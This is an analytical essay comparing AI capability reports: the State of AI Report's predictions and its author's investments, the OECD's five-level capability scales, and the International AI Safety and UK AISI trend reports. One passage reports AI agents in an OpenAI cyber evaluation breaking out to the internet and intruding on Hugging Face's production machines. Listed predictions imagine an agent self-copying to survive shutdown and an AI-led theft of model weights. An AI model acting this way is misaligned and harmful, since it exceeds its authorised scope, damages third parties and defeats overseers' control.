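A lower Brier score is better. Suppose two forecasters publish the same ten predictions and five come true. If one gave each prediction a 50% chance and the other gave each a 90% chance, the first scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.41, which is worse because half of the confident predictions failed. The State of AI Report's scorecard would show both as 50%.

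Other people have supplied some of the missing probabilities. In October 2025, Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet how likely each new prediction was.

| Prediction from the 2025 edition | GPT-5 Pro | Claude Sonnet | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents make over 5% of a major retailer's online sales, and advertising spending on agents reaches $5 billion | 18% | 8% | Miss |
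| A major laboratory returns to open models | 22% | 25% | Hit |
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | 36% | 15% | Partial |
| A cyberattack leads to an emergency NATO or UN debate | 25% | 12% | Partial |
| An AI-generated game becomes the most watched on Twitch | 14% | 3% | Miss |
| "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign policy doctrine | 25% | 20% | Miss |
| A film made with AI wins praise and causes a backlash | 68% | 55% | Partial |
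| A Chinese laboratory tops a major leaderboard | 74% | 60% | Hit |
| Opposition to data centres sways US elections | 23% | 18% | Partial |
| Trump issues an unconstitutional order against state AI laws | 35% | 35% | Partial |

GPT-5 Pro's probabilities add up to 3.4 expected hits (Mowshowitz gives the total as 3.1) and Claude Sonnet's add up to 2.5. Benaich got two hits, which is below both totals, or 4.5 with half credit for partials, which is above both. Either result could be luck, since the number of hits would typically differ from GPT-5 Pro's total by about 1.4 if the ten outcomes are independent. The models' probabilities for the last prediction were also for a looser version that did not mention the Supreme Court.

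Human readers had quite different impressions of the same list. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, says most of the predictions seemed like "matters of course". Two of the ten proved correct, which suggests they were less obvious than the reviewer thought.

One similar comparison comes from late 2020, when 31 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus estimated how many of the eight predictions in that year's report Benaich and Hogarth would judge to have come true. The median estimate was about four, and the result was five (Metaculus, *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true*, 2020). This is weak evidence of foresight by Benaich and Hogarth, who again judged their own predictions.

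Benaich also graded the prediction of a Chinese lead on a leaderboard as a hit, because Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's web development table in July 2026. The scorecard states that this lead was on one task and not overall. Someone who sees only the word "Hit" could easily think a Chinese model led overall, although the same edition's account of the frontier names three American companies.

### The predictions for 2027

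Five of the nine new predictions are about what AI systems will be able to do. The other four concern card companies' rules for purchases by AI agents, a state law on consumers' agents, stock trading by agents and the sale of cyberdefence products.

| Capability prediction for 2027 | What a grader would need |
|---|---|
| With no change of model, an agent fails half as often on new tasks once it has worked for customers for a month | Failure rates on comparable tasks at the start and end of the month |
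| AI agents that choose their own research questions do better at improving models than a team led by people, given the same time and computing power | A controlled contest and an agreed way to judge the research |
| An AI-led cyberattack steals the complete weights of a closed frontier model | A victim that admits the theft, and evidence that AI led it |
| A deployed agent copies itself elsewhere and keeps operating after the original is shut down | A confirmed incident outside a test |
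| "AGI 2027" | A definition of AGI |

The first of these is the best measure of progress because it has a threshold and isolates one ability, learning on the job, which an ordinary benchmark score would combine with the quality of the underlying model. To meet the threshold, an agent that fails 20% of its tasks in the first week would have to fail no more than 10% by the end of the month.

The last is the entire text of a prediction. According to the 2025 deck, AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a machine that could match the full range of human cognitive ability across all economically valuable tasks, though the term has no agreed definition. If Benaich grades the prediction against that wording, he will have to decide what counts as "all". Visitors to the website can vote on the open predictions, and a dated record of those votes would give future readers at least the crowd's probabilities.

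### Independence and investments

Air Street Capital calls the report independent because no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it, and in that sense it is more independent than the AI Index. But Air Street pays for the report and makes money when AI companies grow. It invests between $500,000 and $10 million at a time. The firm announced a new $232 million fund for AI companies in its April newsletter, Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2026), where it also said it was hiring analysts for the report.

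Benaich discloses the conflict on a slide near the end of the 2023 and 2024 decks, where the authors declare that they invest in or advise companies whose work they cite. They don't name the companies or say where in the deck they appear. They refer readers to the firm's online portfolio, so a reader who wants to know whether a particular slide describes one of Benaich's investments has to check every company on it against that list.

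Benaich is more direct in his 2026 launch essay. He writes that robotics is approaching the kind of moment language models had with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and says he sees this through his investments in Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey. He supports the claim with results from three companies, including Wayve and Odyssey, and the Odyssey results come from the company's own experiments. Readers can therefore see that he has a financial interest in the optimistic reading, though he may well be right about robotics, and an investor probably does see such work earlier than most people. He also names Profluent, which designs proteins with AI, as one of his portfolio companies. In his 2025 launch essay, he had praised Profluent's work without mentioning any investment.

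The predictions can involve the same conflict. In October 2022 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that investors would put more than $100 million into organisations dedicated to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. A month later Fortune (2022) mentioned that Hogarth had invested in Anthropic. By the time the prediction was graded, he had left the report to lead the British government's AI safety taskforce, as TIME (2023) noted. Benaich counted the prediction as a hit because Anthropic had raised up to $4 billion. The sum was more than enough, but it is debatable whether a company that sells its own models is "dedicated" to alignment, and an investor in the company may judge that differently from other people.

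The likely bias is towards AI as an industry more than towards any one developer. Dubach (2025), in a post on a personal blog, gives the survey as an example. It found that 95% of respondents use AI at work or at home, but the 1,200 respondents were AI practitioners who chose to take part. Benaich's website says that the findings describe engaged practitioners and not the general population. He has also predicted bad outcomes for his own market, including a decline in investment in humanoid robots and, in 2022, the failure or cut-price sale of a well-known chip start-up.

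### The case for an opinionated selection

A report limited to a fixed set of benchmarks would have left out some of the most important events in the 2026 edition. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Benaich reports that the agents ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private repositories, and that Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because the safeguards on commercial American models blocked its requests.

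An informed editor can also tell readers when to distrust a number. In 2024 Benaich noted that Arena's voters had given GPT-4o and its much smaller version, GPT-4o mini, the same score. He passed on the concern that the ranking mostly reflected which writing style people preferred. He also covered faults in benchmarks, citing a review of MMLU in which 57% of the virology questions examined contained errors.

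Some of his judgements rest only on his own use of the models. He thought Claude Opus 4.6 was good, Opus 5 a step back and Opus 5.5 good again. Nobody can check these impressions, but he presents them openly as his own experience, and many users would find them more helpful than a one-point difference on a saturated test. The reviewer at DeepLearning.AI valued the consistent perspective from year to year, which one author can maintain more easily than a committee.

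Readers who want a trend as well need a few measures that stay the same. Benaich has started to provide them. The 2026 edition includes a chart that tracks the benchmarks from the previous year's report and shows scores nearing their ceilings. Updating such a chart every October would take up one slide out of several hundred.

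## The OECD's five-level scales of AI capability

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators rate AI on nine abilities, each on a scale from level 1 (problems that AI solved long ago) to level 5 (everything people can do with that ability). In its first ratings, from June 2025, the OECD put AI at level 2 on five scales and at level 3 on the other four. The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024.

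Unlike most benchmarks in the AI Index, the scales should not need replacing when AI improves. The OECD argues that human abilities change very little, so a scale that ends at full human ability can stay the same while AI moves up the levels. A rating from 2030 would then mean the same as one from 2025. This works only if the level descriptions are precise enough for different experts to apply them in the same way, and if somebody keeps the ratings up to date.

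### Why the OECD started from human abilities

The OECD has tested 15-year-olds in its PISA surveys for 25 years, and its AI and Future of Skills team wants to test AI in a similar way. In *From PISA to AI*, a blog post about the scales, the team argues that few people outside a small technical community understand benchmark results. It gives the example of the 0.893 that OpenAI's o1 model scored on MMLU-Pro. An employment minister can't tell from that number whether AI could manage a rowdy classroom or negotiate a contract.

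Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks. The OECD sees two problems with describing AI this way. A modern economy has tens of thousands of different tasks, and most of them need several skills that AI may have mastered to very different degrees. A short list of abilities is easier to explain, and an analyst can still connect it to jobs by asking how much of each ability a job requires.

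The AI Index compares many benchmark scores with a human baseline, so the OECD exaggerates the contrast when it writes that the Index presents benchmark performance "without any comparison to human abilities". The main difference is that a human baseline is a score on one test, while an OECD level describes a whole ability, including parts that nobody has tested.

### The nine ratings

Hallucination, which appears in the table, is the tendency of language models to make false statements that sound plausible. Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking, for example by noticing what one doesn't know.

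| Scale | Rating | Systems behind the rating | What kept AI from the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o | Weak analytical reasoning, hallucination, no learning after training |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | GPT-4o has no body or identity; AIBO solves only very simple social problems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Programs for planning and for checking designs by logical rules | Unreliable on problems described in everyday language |
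| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program | No intentions of its own, poor self-assessment |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with judging their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models | No gradual learning from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised computer vision systems | Large changes in lighting or in the objects shown |
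| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in factories | Clutter and changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | Tasks with several steps, working with people |

Each rating is for the best AI system of any kind, so the table does not describe any single product. The team rated language models at only level 1 in problem solving, below much older kinds of software that follow explicit logical rules. The OECD calls language models "typical level 2 systems" in creativity, and the published rating of 3 comes from AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind described in 2017 and that found surprising moves in chess. Readers who see that rating will probably think of chatbots and image generators instead.

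The low rating for language models in problem solving is surprising, because the same team writes that ChatGPT outperforms most students on PISA. The OECD explains that the models can take in problems in ordinary language, which is a level 3 skill, but are "brittle" and reliably handle only level 1 problems. The experts were not persuaded that a model with a good exam result would also succeed on slightly different questions.

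### How the experts built and applied the scales

Before it had any scales, the project tried to organise tests by human ability. For the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, experts worked out ways to select good tests and combine them into single indicators, and they mapped the main language benchmarks onto a framework of human language competence. The team later settled on nine abilities that together should cover what people use in their jobs. Much of the scales' content also came from psychology. The creativity scale, for instance, starts from theories of human creativity by Margaret Boden and Mel Rhodes, and the knowledge scale distinguishes facts a person can state from skills a person can only perform.

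A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts then developed the scales. Each scale had its own team, ranging from one author for manipulation to fourteen for social interaction. The teams first chose dimensions, the separate things that make a task harder. For manipulation, these include the movements a robot has to make, the objects it handles and its surroundings. The teams then described five levels, each of which had to differ in kind from the one below, not just by a better score.

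The OECD ordered the levels by how difficult tasks are for AI, which is often the reverse of how difficult they are for people. On the knowledge scale, typical tasks at level 1 include financial accounting, while level 4 includes household tasks and supporting the elderly. Computers have handled structured records, such as those used in accounting, well for decades.

Next, the experts matched tests and other evidence to the levels. The OECD describes a different procedure for almost every scale. For problem solving, the authors found five to ten AI benchmarks for each level. For vision, they examined 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and judged 32 component skills, such as detecting motion. They based their judgements of these skills on the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT.

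The metacognition team used a more quantitative method. It estimated how much metacognition each question in three benchmarks demanded and compared those estimates with how well language models performed. Its rating was "levels 2-3", which became a 2 in the OECD's summary table. The team names two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so some of the evidence on this scale was at least twenty months old when the OECD settled the ratings.

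The experts then judged whether AI performed consistently at a level. On vision, half of the sampled applications were at level 2, a substantial number were at levels 1 and 3, and three were at level 4. The rating of 3 is the highest level at which the experts found robust performance, rather than the average or best result.

The OECD gives two versions of the rule for awarding a level. In the overview, a system must reliably possess "most aspects" of the description, while in the methods chapter, AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level, although a specific system may lack some of them. The difference affects the language rating. The experts placed the best models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3, and chose 3 because the models fulfilled most of the description. The rating would have been 2 if a single system had needed to fulfil all of it.

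Finally, 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the scales in late 2024. Some assessed whether the framework was comprehensive, and others assessed individual scales in their own fields.

### Levels without a benchmark

No suitable test exists for many of the higher levels, so the experts used other evidence to estimate what AI could do. Elena Messina, who wrote the manipulation scale, found eleven benchmark tasks for its lower levels but none that covered level 4 or 5 comprehensively. For creativity, the experts found no comprehensive benchmark and relied on examples of systems and their output. For robotic intelligence, they combined published research with workshops and interviews to establish what researchers agreed on.

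Another approach is to reason from a system's design. OECD experts did this for knowledge, learning and memory by asking what kinds of information a system can store, retrieve and learn. If a model's parameters no longer change after release, experts can conclude without a test that it cannot keep learning in the way level 4 requires. But this method reveals little about how well a system does what its design allows. It could also miss indirect ways to keep learning, such as saving notes and consulting them later.

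The lack of agreed tests probably makes the ratings more cautious. A developer can show that its model solves 90% of a set of problems, but it can't easily show that a robot meets the description of level 4 when no one has agreed on the tasks, the conditions or a pass mark. The experts then have to accept the company's demonstrations or wait for better evidence. Demonstrations tend to be selective, so waiting seems reasonable, but AI could then reach a level some time before the ratings show it.

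### The language scale from keyword search to human equivalence

The language scale combines six dimensions: the meaning a system can understand and express, the forms of communication it can handle, the number of languages it covers, and its ability to access knowledge, to reason and to learn. The OECD describes every dimension in a few words at each level.

| Level | Understanding and expression | Languages | Learning | Typical task |
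|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Relies on keyword matching or highlighting" | One | Rules written by people | Keyword search on the web |
| 2 | "Produces grammatically correct language" | The best-resourced languages | Retraining, perhaps with a new design | Analysing sentence structure |
| 3 | "Reliably interprets and generates correct meanings" | A variety, even with modest training data | "fine tuning and post-processing" | Scoring essays |
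| 4 | "Appropriately interprets context in communication" | A highly diverse set, including some with little data | "Continuous learning" | Dialogue |
| 5 | "capturing style, tone and humour" | Any language, learned on the spot | "lifelong learning" | Describing videos |

Language has far more tests than most of the other abilities. Researchers usually divide language processing into about 40 types of task, such as translation and answering questions. Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro, who wrote the language scale, sampled half of these types and considered at least one major benchmark for each. They found that performance on a task often matches one level of the scale, but the level can change when researchers make the test harder.

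The OECD rated models such as the one behind ChatGPT at roughly level 3. The models had extensive knowledge, worked in many languages and improved through fine-tuning, which is additional training on selected examples. It put Apple's assistant Siri at a low level 2 because its knowledge and reasoning were weaker. The language models' main weaknesses were their reasoning, their hallucinations and their inability to keep learning.

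The OECD's summary table credits AI at level 3 with "advanced logical and social reasoning ability". The full description of the level mentions only "some forms of problem solving, logic and social reasoning", and the commentary below the table says the models are unable "to engage in well-formed analytical reasoning". Whoever shortened the description for the table seems to have dropped an important qualification.

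To reach level 4, a model from late 2026 would need to follow context in long conversations, including what a speaker implies but does not say. It would have to handle text, speech, images and video, and work well in languages with little written material, not just in English or Chinese. It would also need to draw on knowledge from across the web to analyse complex subjects. A convincing evaluation would test all these abilities together, for instance with spoken conversations about recent events in a few dozen languages.

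Weak reasoning is no longer a good argument for keeping the OECD rating at level 3. In CAISI's 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 answered almost every science and mathematics question correctly, and AI has contributed to solving open research problems. Hallucination is harder to assess from these results, because a model can solve difficult problems and still invent a reference.

Continuous learning is the hardest requirement to interpret. According to the level 4 description, it "allows major version releases without significant architectural changes". This could mean only that a developer can improve a model substantially while keeping its basic design, which would be fairly easy to show. It could also mean that the model itself keeps learning from experience, as the OECD's criticism of the 2024 models suggests. Benaich's prediction for 2027 about agents that learn on the job would be a good test of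 this stricter reading.

Under the "most aspects" rule, a model might not need to learn continuously to earn a 4. The 2024 models received a 3 despite three acknowledged weaknesses, and a late-2026 model that did well on every dimension except continuous learning would have at least as good a claim to a 4. Language models probably already merit a higher rating on this scale, although that could still depend on the evidence on less common languages.

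### Criticisms and the OECD's replies

The OECD discusses limitations raised in peer review without attributing them to individual reviewers, and it acknowledges other problems elsewhere in the report. It presents the scales as a beta version partly because of these shortcomings.

One problem is that the steps between levels are uneven. Moving from level 2 to level 3 may take much more progress on one scale than on another, and the scales place the same advance at different levels. In the OECD's example, solving hallucination is at level 5 on the language and knowledge scales, but a related skill, critically evaluating one's own knowledge, is at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD says it may need to harmonise these placements in future versions, and that the differences reflect disagreement among experts about how hard the problem is.

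The examples can be uneven in difficulty even within one scale. At level 1 of metacognition, a robot has to cook a soup for lactose-intolerant guests and estimate how long it will take. At level 5, an assistant has to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse and email it to a colleague. Today's desktop agents could plausibly do the second task, while cooking in a real kitchen is still very difficult for robots. The scale is meant to measure how much self-monitoring a task needs, separately from its overall difficulty, but most readers will not make that distinction.

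Because the steps are uneven, the ratings are also more useful for comparing AI with the written descriptions than for measuring its distance from the top. All nine ratings are 2 or 3, but this doesn't necessarily mean that AI is about halfway to human ability. The OECD explains that the pattern is an indirect consequence of how it built the scales, because the experts put past achievements at the lower levels and remaining challenges at the upper ones. A different group could have divided the same history into five levels and placed AI at 4 without disagreeing about what AI can do.

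Another criticism is that each level bundles several abilities together. GPT-4o and AIBO both have a 2 for social interaction, although GPT-4o has a strong memory for conversations and no body, while AIBO has a body and very limited problem-solving skills. This bundling also means that a purely text-based counsellor could never reach level 5, however well it understood people, because full social interaction on this scale includes having a body. The OECD responds that the ratings reflect the general state of the art, not specific systems. It also plans to deal with capabilities that overlap between scales.

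The OECD is also concerned about relying on judgement, and lists the shortage of formal tests in areas such as creativity and social interaction as a major limitation. It plans to collect more benchmarks, create new ones and survey experts regularly. One advantage of judgement is that an expert can discount a test result when the answers may have been in the training data. But a judgement that a system is "brittle" is much harder to check than a benchmark score, because another researcher can rerun the benchmark. The OECD acknowledges that many researchers may disagree with its ratings.

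The scales also differ in which humans AI must match to reach the top level. On the creativity scale, level 4 matches the general population and level 5 matches "world-class human creators". On the manipulation scale, a robot at level 5 would match a skilled person. The OECD admits that the scales compare AI sometimes with average people and sometimes with experts, and it wants to make the comparisons more consistent or vary them deliberately. One solution would be to state what share of people can do the tasks at each level.

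Some level 5 descriptions include abilities that no human has. No one has the "unlimited, adaptive social memory" in the social interaction scale, or can learn any language on the spot. If experts apply these words literally, AI could exceed every person in most respects and still not reach level 5. This weakens the OECD's suggestion that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence.

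A scale that ends at human ability also can't show progress beyond it. The OECD distinguishes between doing human tasks faster or more accurately, which many systems already do at the lower levels, and doing things that people can't do at all. It may extend the scales to cover the latter. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead uses 18 scales with no upper limit. A person or a language model can follow written rules to assign each test question a demand level, and new, harder questions extend the scale. The OECD's upper limit is still practical for officials who want to compare AI with workers, because they don't need to measure abilities that no worker has.

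### The draft consciousness scale

The experts also drafted a scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta release but included in its technical report, a companion volume with the detailed methods for all nine published scales. The June 2025 report describes this volume as released alongside it, but the volume's publication date is 14 November 2025, so readers may have waited five months for the full details.

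The draft has already caused some confusion. Bortolaso's (2025) summary on a European Union website, *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, lists consciousness as one of ten indicators without mentioning that the OECD left it out of the release. There are still only nine scales with official ratings. Consciousness would also fit poorly with the others, which describe what a system can do, because a system might be able to do all of it whether or not it had any experiences.

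### Comparing the ratings with occupations

The scales became more directly useful to labour ministries in 2026, when the OECD connected them to jobs. OECD staff introduced a database of occupations and some first findings at a conference on 1 April, in the session *AI's Implications for work* (2026). *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper released on 26 May, compares the level of each ability that an occupation requires with the level AI has reached, and combines the differences in an AI Capability Gap index. A smaller gap means AI is closer to being able to do the work, so the occupation is more exposed.

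The OECD had outlined the basic method a year earlier. Job experts would judge the levels required for a sample of occupations and tasks, and the team would use AI and statistics to extend these judgements to the rest of O*NET, an American database of about 900 occupations. In the OECD's example of teaching, adapting lessons to the needs of different students requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving.

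A simple version of the calculation, which subtracts the published ratings from these requirements, gives the following result:

| Ability | Level required | AI rating | Gap | Gap if language and problem solving rise by one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | | 7 | 5 |

In this example, two plausible changes to the ratings reduce the gap by more than a quarter. A gap index can be no more current than the ratings it uses, whatever its exact formula.

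According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative support had the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. The gaps were larger for occupations that depend on judgement, social interaction or varied physical work. The OECD stresses that the measure does not predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and what people want machines to do.

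Food preparation's place near the top shows why a total needs careful reading. Suppose one job requires level 5 in manipulation, three levels above AI's current rating, and AI meets all its other requirements. A second job requires one level more than AI has reached on each of four scales. The first job looks more exposed because its total gap is three and the second's is four. But no robot could do the first job without a very large advance in dexterity, while fairly modest progress might be enough for the second. Totals also treat every step between levels as equal, which the scales do not justify. The results for the nine separate abilities are probably more informative, and the working paper reports that some occupations are more exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics.

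### Planned updates and the ratings in December 2026

The OECD planned to develop a procedure for updating the scales during 2025 and make the first update at the beginning of 2026. Staff would follow new results on the benchmarks linked to the scales, search the research literature for new tests, and use both to write statements about AI's current level. The OECD's network of AI researchers and psychologists would then check these statements. For abilities that public tests don't cover, the OECD planned to launch a panel of experts in 2026 and survey them monthly.

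The OECD planned an online repository from the start. Researchers can submit benchmarks and other evaluations, and the OECD and its experts decide which are suitable for future ratings. The OECD wants the collection to cover all nine abilities and all five levels. If it succeeds, outsiders will see where tests are missing. The OECD also planned a workshop in 2026 to choose levels that need new tests or competitions, with development to begin in 2027. It does not seem to have published anything from that workshop, which was separate from the April conference session.

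The team has repeated its intention to update the scales. *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a notice on the European Commission's Futurium website, lists keeping the indicators up to date as one of the project's two priorities for 2026. As of June that year, the exposure measure was the only new 2026 publication on the scales in the list kept by the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project. In July the OECD still described the indicators as a beta version.

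No revised rating appears to have come out by December 2026. The OECD had said its next edition would rate reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Both are now well over a year old, and several generations of stronger models have followed.

The delay probably affects some scales much more than others. Level 3 of problem solving includes word problems like those on standardised tests in mathematics and science, and the best models now answer such questions almost perfectly. To be rated at level 3, they would still have to show that they can reason reliably about people's intentions and ethical questions. The evidence for raising the manipulation rating is weaker. Level 3 of that scale includes setting a table for a meal, and even in the simulated homes of BEHAVIOR-1K, the winning software failed at most chores in 2025.

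## The International AI Safety Report and the UK's Frontier AI Trends Report

Two government-backed reports describe what AI can do using very different evidence. The International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contribute, reviews published research. The UK's Frontier AI Trends Report presents tests run by the AI Security Institute, a government body, and many of those tests remain unpublished.

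### Who writes, who comments and who decides

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and has ultimate responsibility for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a writing team of over 30 people works under him and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations.

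The panel "provided technical feedback only", and the writers decide which comments to adopt. A government's nominee can therefore object to a sentence but can't remove it. Companies have the same right to comment. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI reviewed the second. Two members of the AI Index's steering committee, Raymond Perrault and James Manyika, were informal reviewers in 2026, so the annual reports aren't entirely separate.

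The first full edition had panel members from 30 countries, including an official from the US Department of Commerce. Bengio's web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 29 countries, plus the UN, the OECD and the EU. The United States is the only country from the first panel missing from the new list, although many of the writers work at American universities. The report's phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is accurate only if the three organisations are included.

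The International AI Safety Report marks many citations of work by AI companies with an asterisk, which the AI Index's charts do not do. In the 2026 report's chapter on capabilities, two prominent scores have asterisks, over 90% on MMLU and over 80% on GPQA, and both are figures that developers reported.

### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) covers evidence up to 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI announced test scores for its o3 model that were well above those of any earlier model. Bengio left the findings unchanged but added a two-page note at the front, and footnotes to several key findings refer readers to the note. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought out of reach.

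The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025. It came out on 3 February 2026, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026).

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 70%, level with experts | Over 80%, above experts |
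| Mathematics | 94.8% on MATH | Gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad; about 25% on FrontierMath |
| Programming | Best score on a subset of SWE-bench rose from 22% to 45% in four months | Tasks of about 30 minutes at an 80% success rate, with the length doubling every seven months |
| Help for programmers | Productivity gains from 8% to 56% | Some tasks done 20–30% faster, but one study found experienced programmers 19% slower |
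| Robots | Can plan movements but not control a robot well enough for housework | Can follow simple commands in unfamiliar, controlled surroundings |
| Progress ahead | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Four scenarios, from a standstill to acceleration |

As in the AI Index, the claim in the first row depends on the human baseline. The International AI Safety Report treats 70% as the level of experts with a doctorate, compared with 81.2% in the AI Index. By the 70% baseline, OpenAI's o1-preview had already caught up with these experts in September 2024.

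The biggest change in method is in the programming row, where the 2026 report relies mainly on task length instead of a percentage score. Its figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, which tested models on 170 software and research tasks. The researchers related each model's success to the time a skilled person needs for a task, then found the task length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time.

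The best systems of 2025 could complete tasks of about two and a half hours at the 50% threshold, but only 20 to 30 minutes at the 80% threshold. On four-hour tasks, their success rate fell below 25%. The report's opening list of key developments says that agents can "reliably complete" some tasks of about half an hour. "Reliably" here means failing one time in five, which the same report says is probably not good enough for many professional uses.

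Both editions also list what "most experts agree" AI can and cannot do. The lists cite no survey, so readers can't tell how large the majority was. All three things that AI could not do in the 2025 list were still there a year later: housework by robots, projects lasting several days, and consistently avoiding false statements. In the list of things AI could do, "small- to medium-sized software engineering tasks" became "narrow, well-defined software tasks". The chapter's evidence shows clear improvement, so the change probably reflects more careful wording rather than a decline in ability. The later edition also added problems that require novel insight to the list of things AI could not do. That item was out of date within a year, because AI systems have since solved open research problems in mathematics.

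The disagreements among experts have also changed. The first edition described some researchers who doubted that language models could reason at all, and others who thought more computing power might be enough to reach human level. The second edition reports broad gains in mathematics and programming from models that work through a problem in steps. It says experts now disagree about whether those gains will carry over to fields such as law, where answers are harder to check.

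The 2026 edition gives more numerical probabilities than the earlier one, whose forecast of "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" could hardly prove wrong. It cites experts who gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Readers will be able to check those figures against the results. In another study, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that AI would make six years' worth of progress in two, and people with a strong record of forecasting in general gave 8%. The report gives no probabilities for the OECD's four scenarios for 2030, but calls all of them plausible.

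Some of the new numbers need care. A summary in the 2026 edition says that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but the main text of the same section has roughly 3,000-fold. Both fit the growth rate it gives, five times a year:

5³ = 125 and 5⁵ = 3,125

It looks as though somebody counted three years of growth in one place and five in the other. "By 2030" is also ambiguous for the length of tasks. If agents could do half-hour tasks at the end of 2025, and the length doubles every seven months, then after m months:

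length = 30 minutes × 2^(m/7)

This comes to 58 hours (about seven working days) at the start of 2030 and 190 hours (more than a working month) at the end of that year. The report's phrase is "several days".

### Updates between the editions

Because the report was yearly, readers had only the January 2025 text and the note on o3 for most of a year in which models improved quickly. In October, Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first of a series of shorter "Key Updates", that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication" and that important changes could take months, or sometimes only weeks.

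The first update covered the areas that had changed most since January. It updated the account of capabilities to include models trained to reason step by step and to work on their own for longer, and revised what those advances meant for biological risks, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI. Bengio's January note had treated step-by-step reasoning as a promising sign from one unreleased model, but nine months later it was the main explanation for recent progress.

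A short update is a sensible compromise because a team of 100 people can't redo a full review every few months, but it leaves readers with two documents to combine. Someone who opens only the January edition will find a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond in the main text and no mention of a later publication. The 2026 edition describes existing reviews of AI capabilities, including itself, as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field".

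### What the AI Security Institute measures

The UK AI Security Institute has tested over 30 advanced models since November 2023. Until the end of 2025, it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out on 18 December 2025 and covers models released between 2022 and October 2025.

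| Task | Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Success rate of the best models | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Cybersecurity tasks | Length of task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour by mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | Score relative to experts with a doctorate | 40% below in 2022 | 60% above in 2025 |

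The second row is the source of the report's best-known claim, that performance in some areas is "doubling every eight months". Strictly, the doubling was in the length of tasks that models could complete. The institute used METR's method but relied on experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person. It describes eight months as an upper bound, so the length may have been doubling faster, but the summary at the front leaves out this qualification.

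The biology figure is a ratio, like the AI Index's comparisons with humans, and can mislead in the same way. The experts scored 38%, so a model 60% above them scored about 61% and still lost roughly four points in ten. In chemistry, the experts scored 48%. A model that scored 60% in both subjects would be 58% ahead of the experts in biology but only 25% ahead in chemistry.

Definitions also shift within the report. The best models now complete half of the "apprentice-level" cybersecurity tasks on average, up from under 9% in late 2023. An apprentice has less than one year of experience according to the summary, but one to three years according to the glossary.

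The institute runs most tests ten times on each model and averages the results, which reduces the effect of luck. For the uncertainty, it works out the model's success rate on every task and then calculates:

standard error = standard deviation of the task success rates ÷ √(number of tasks)

If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, the standard deviation of its success rate across tasks is 0.5, so the standard error of its average is 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and 10 points with 25. The institute doesn't give the number of cybersecurity tasks at each level, so readers can't make this calculation.

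A score also depends on how much effort the testers put in. The institute spent two weeks improving the software that lets one model use tools, and the model's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly ten points, though the model itself had not changed. For this reason, the institute warns that it may underestimate what models can do. It may also underestimate the pace of improvement, because it tested later versions of some older models but plotted the results at the original release dates.

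### Early access and withheld details

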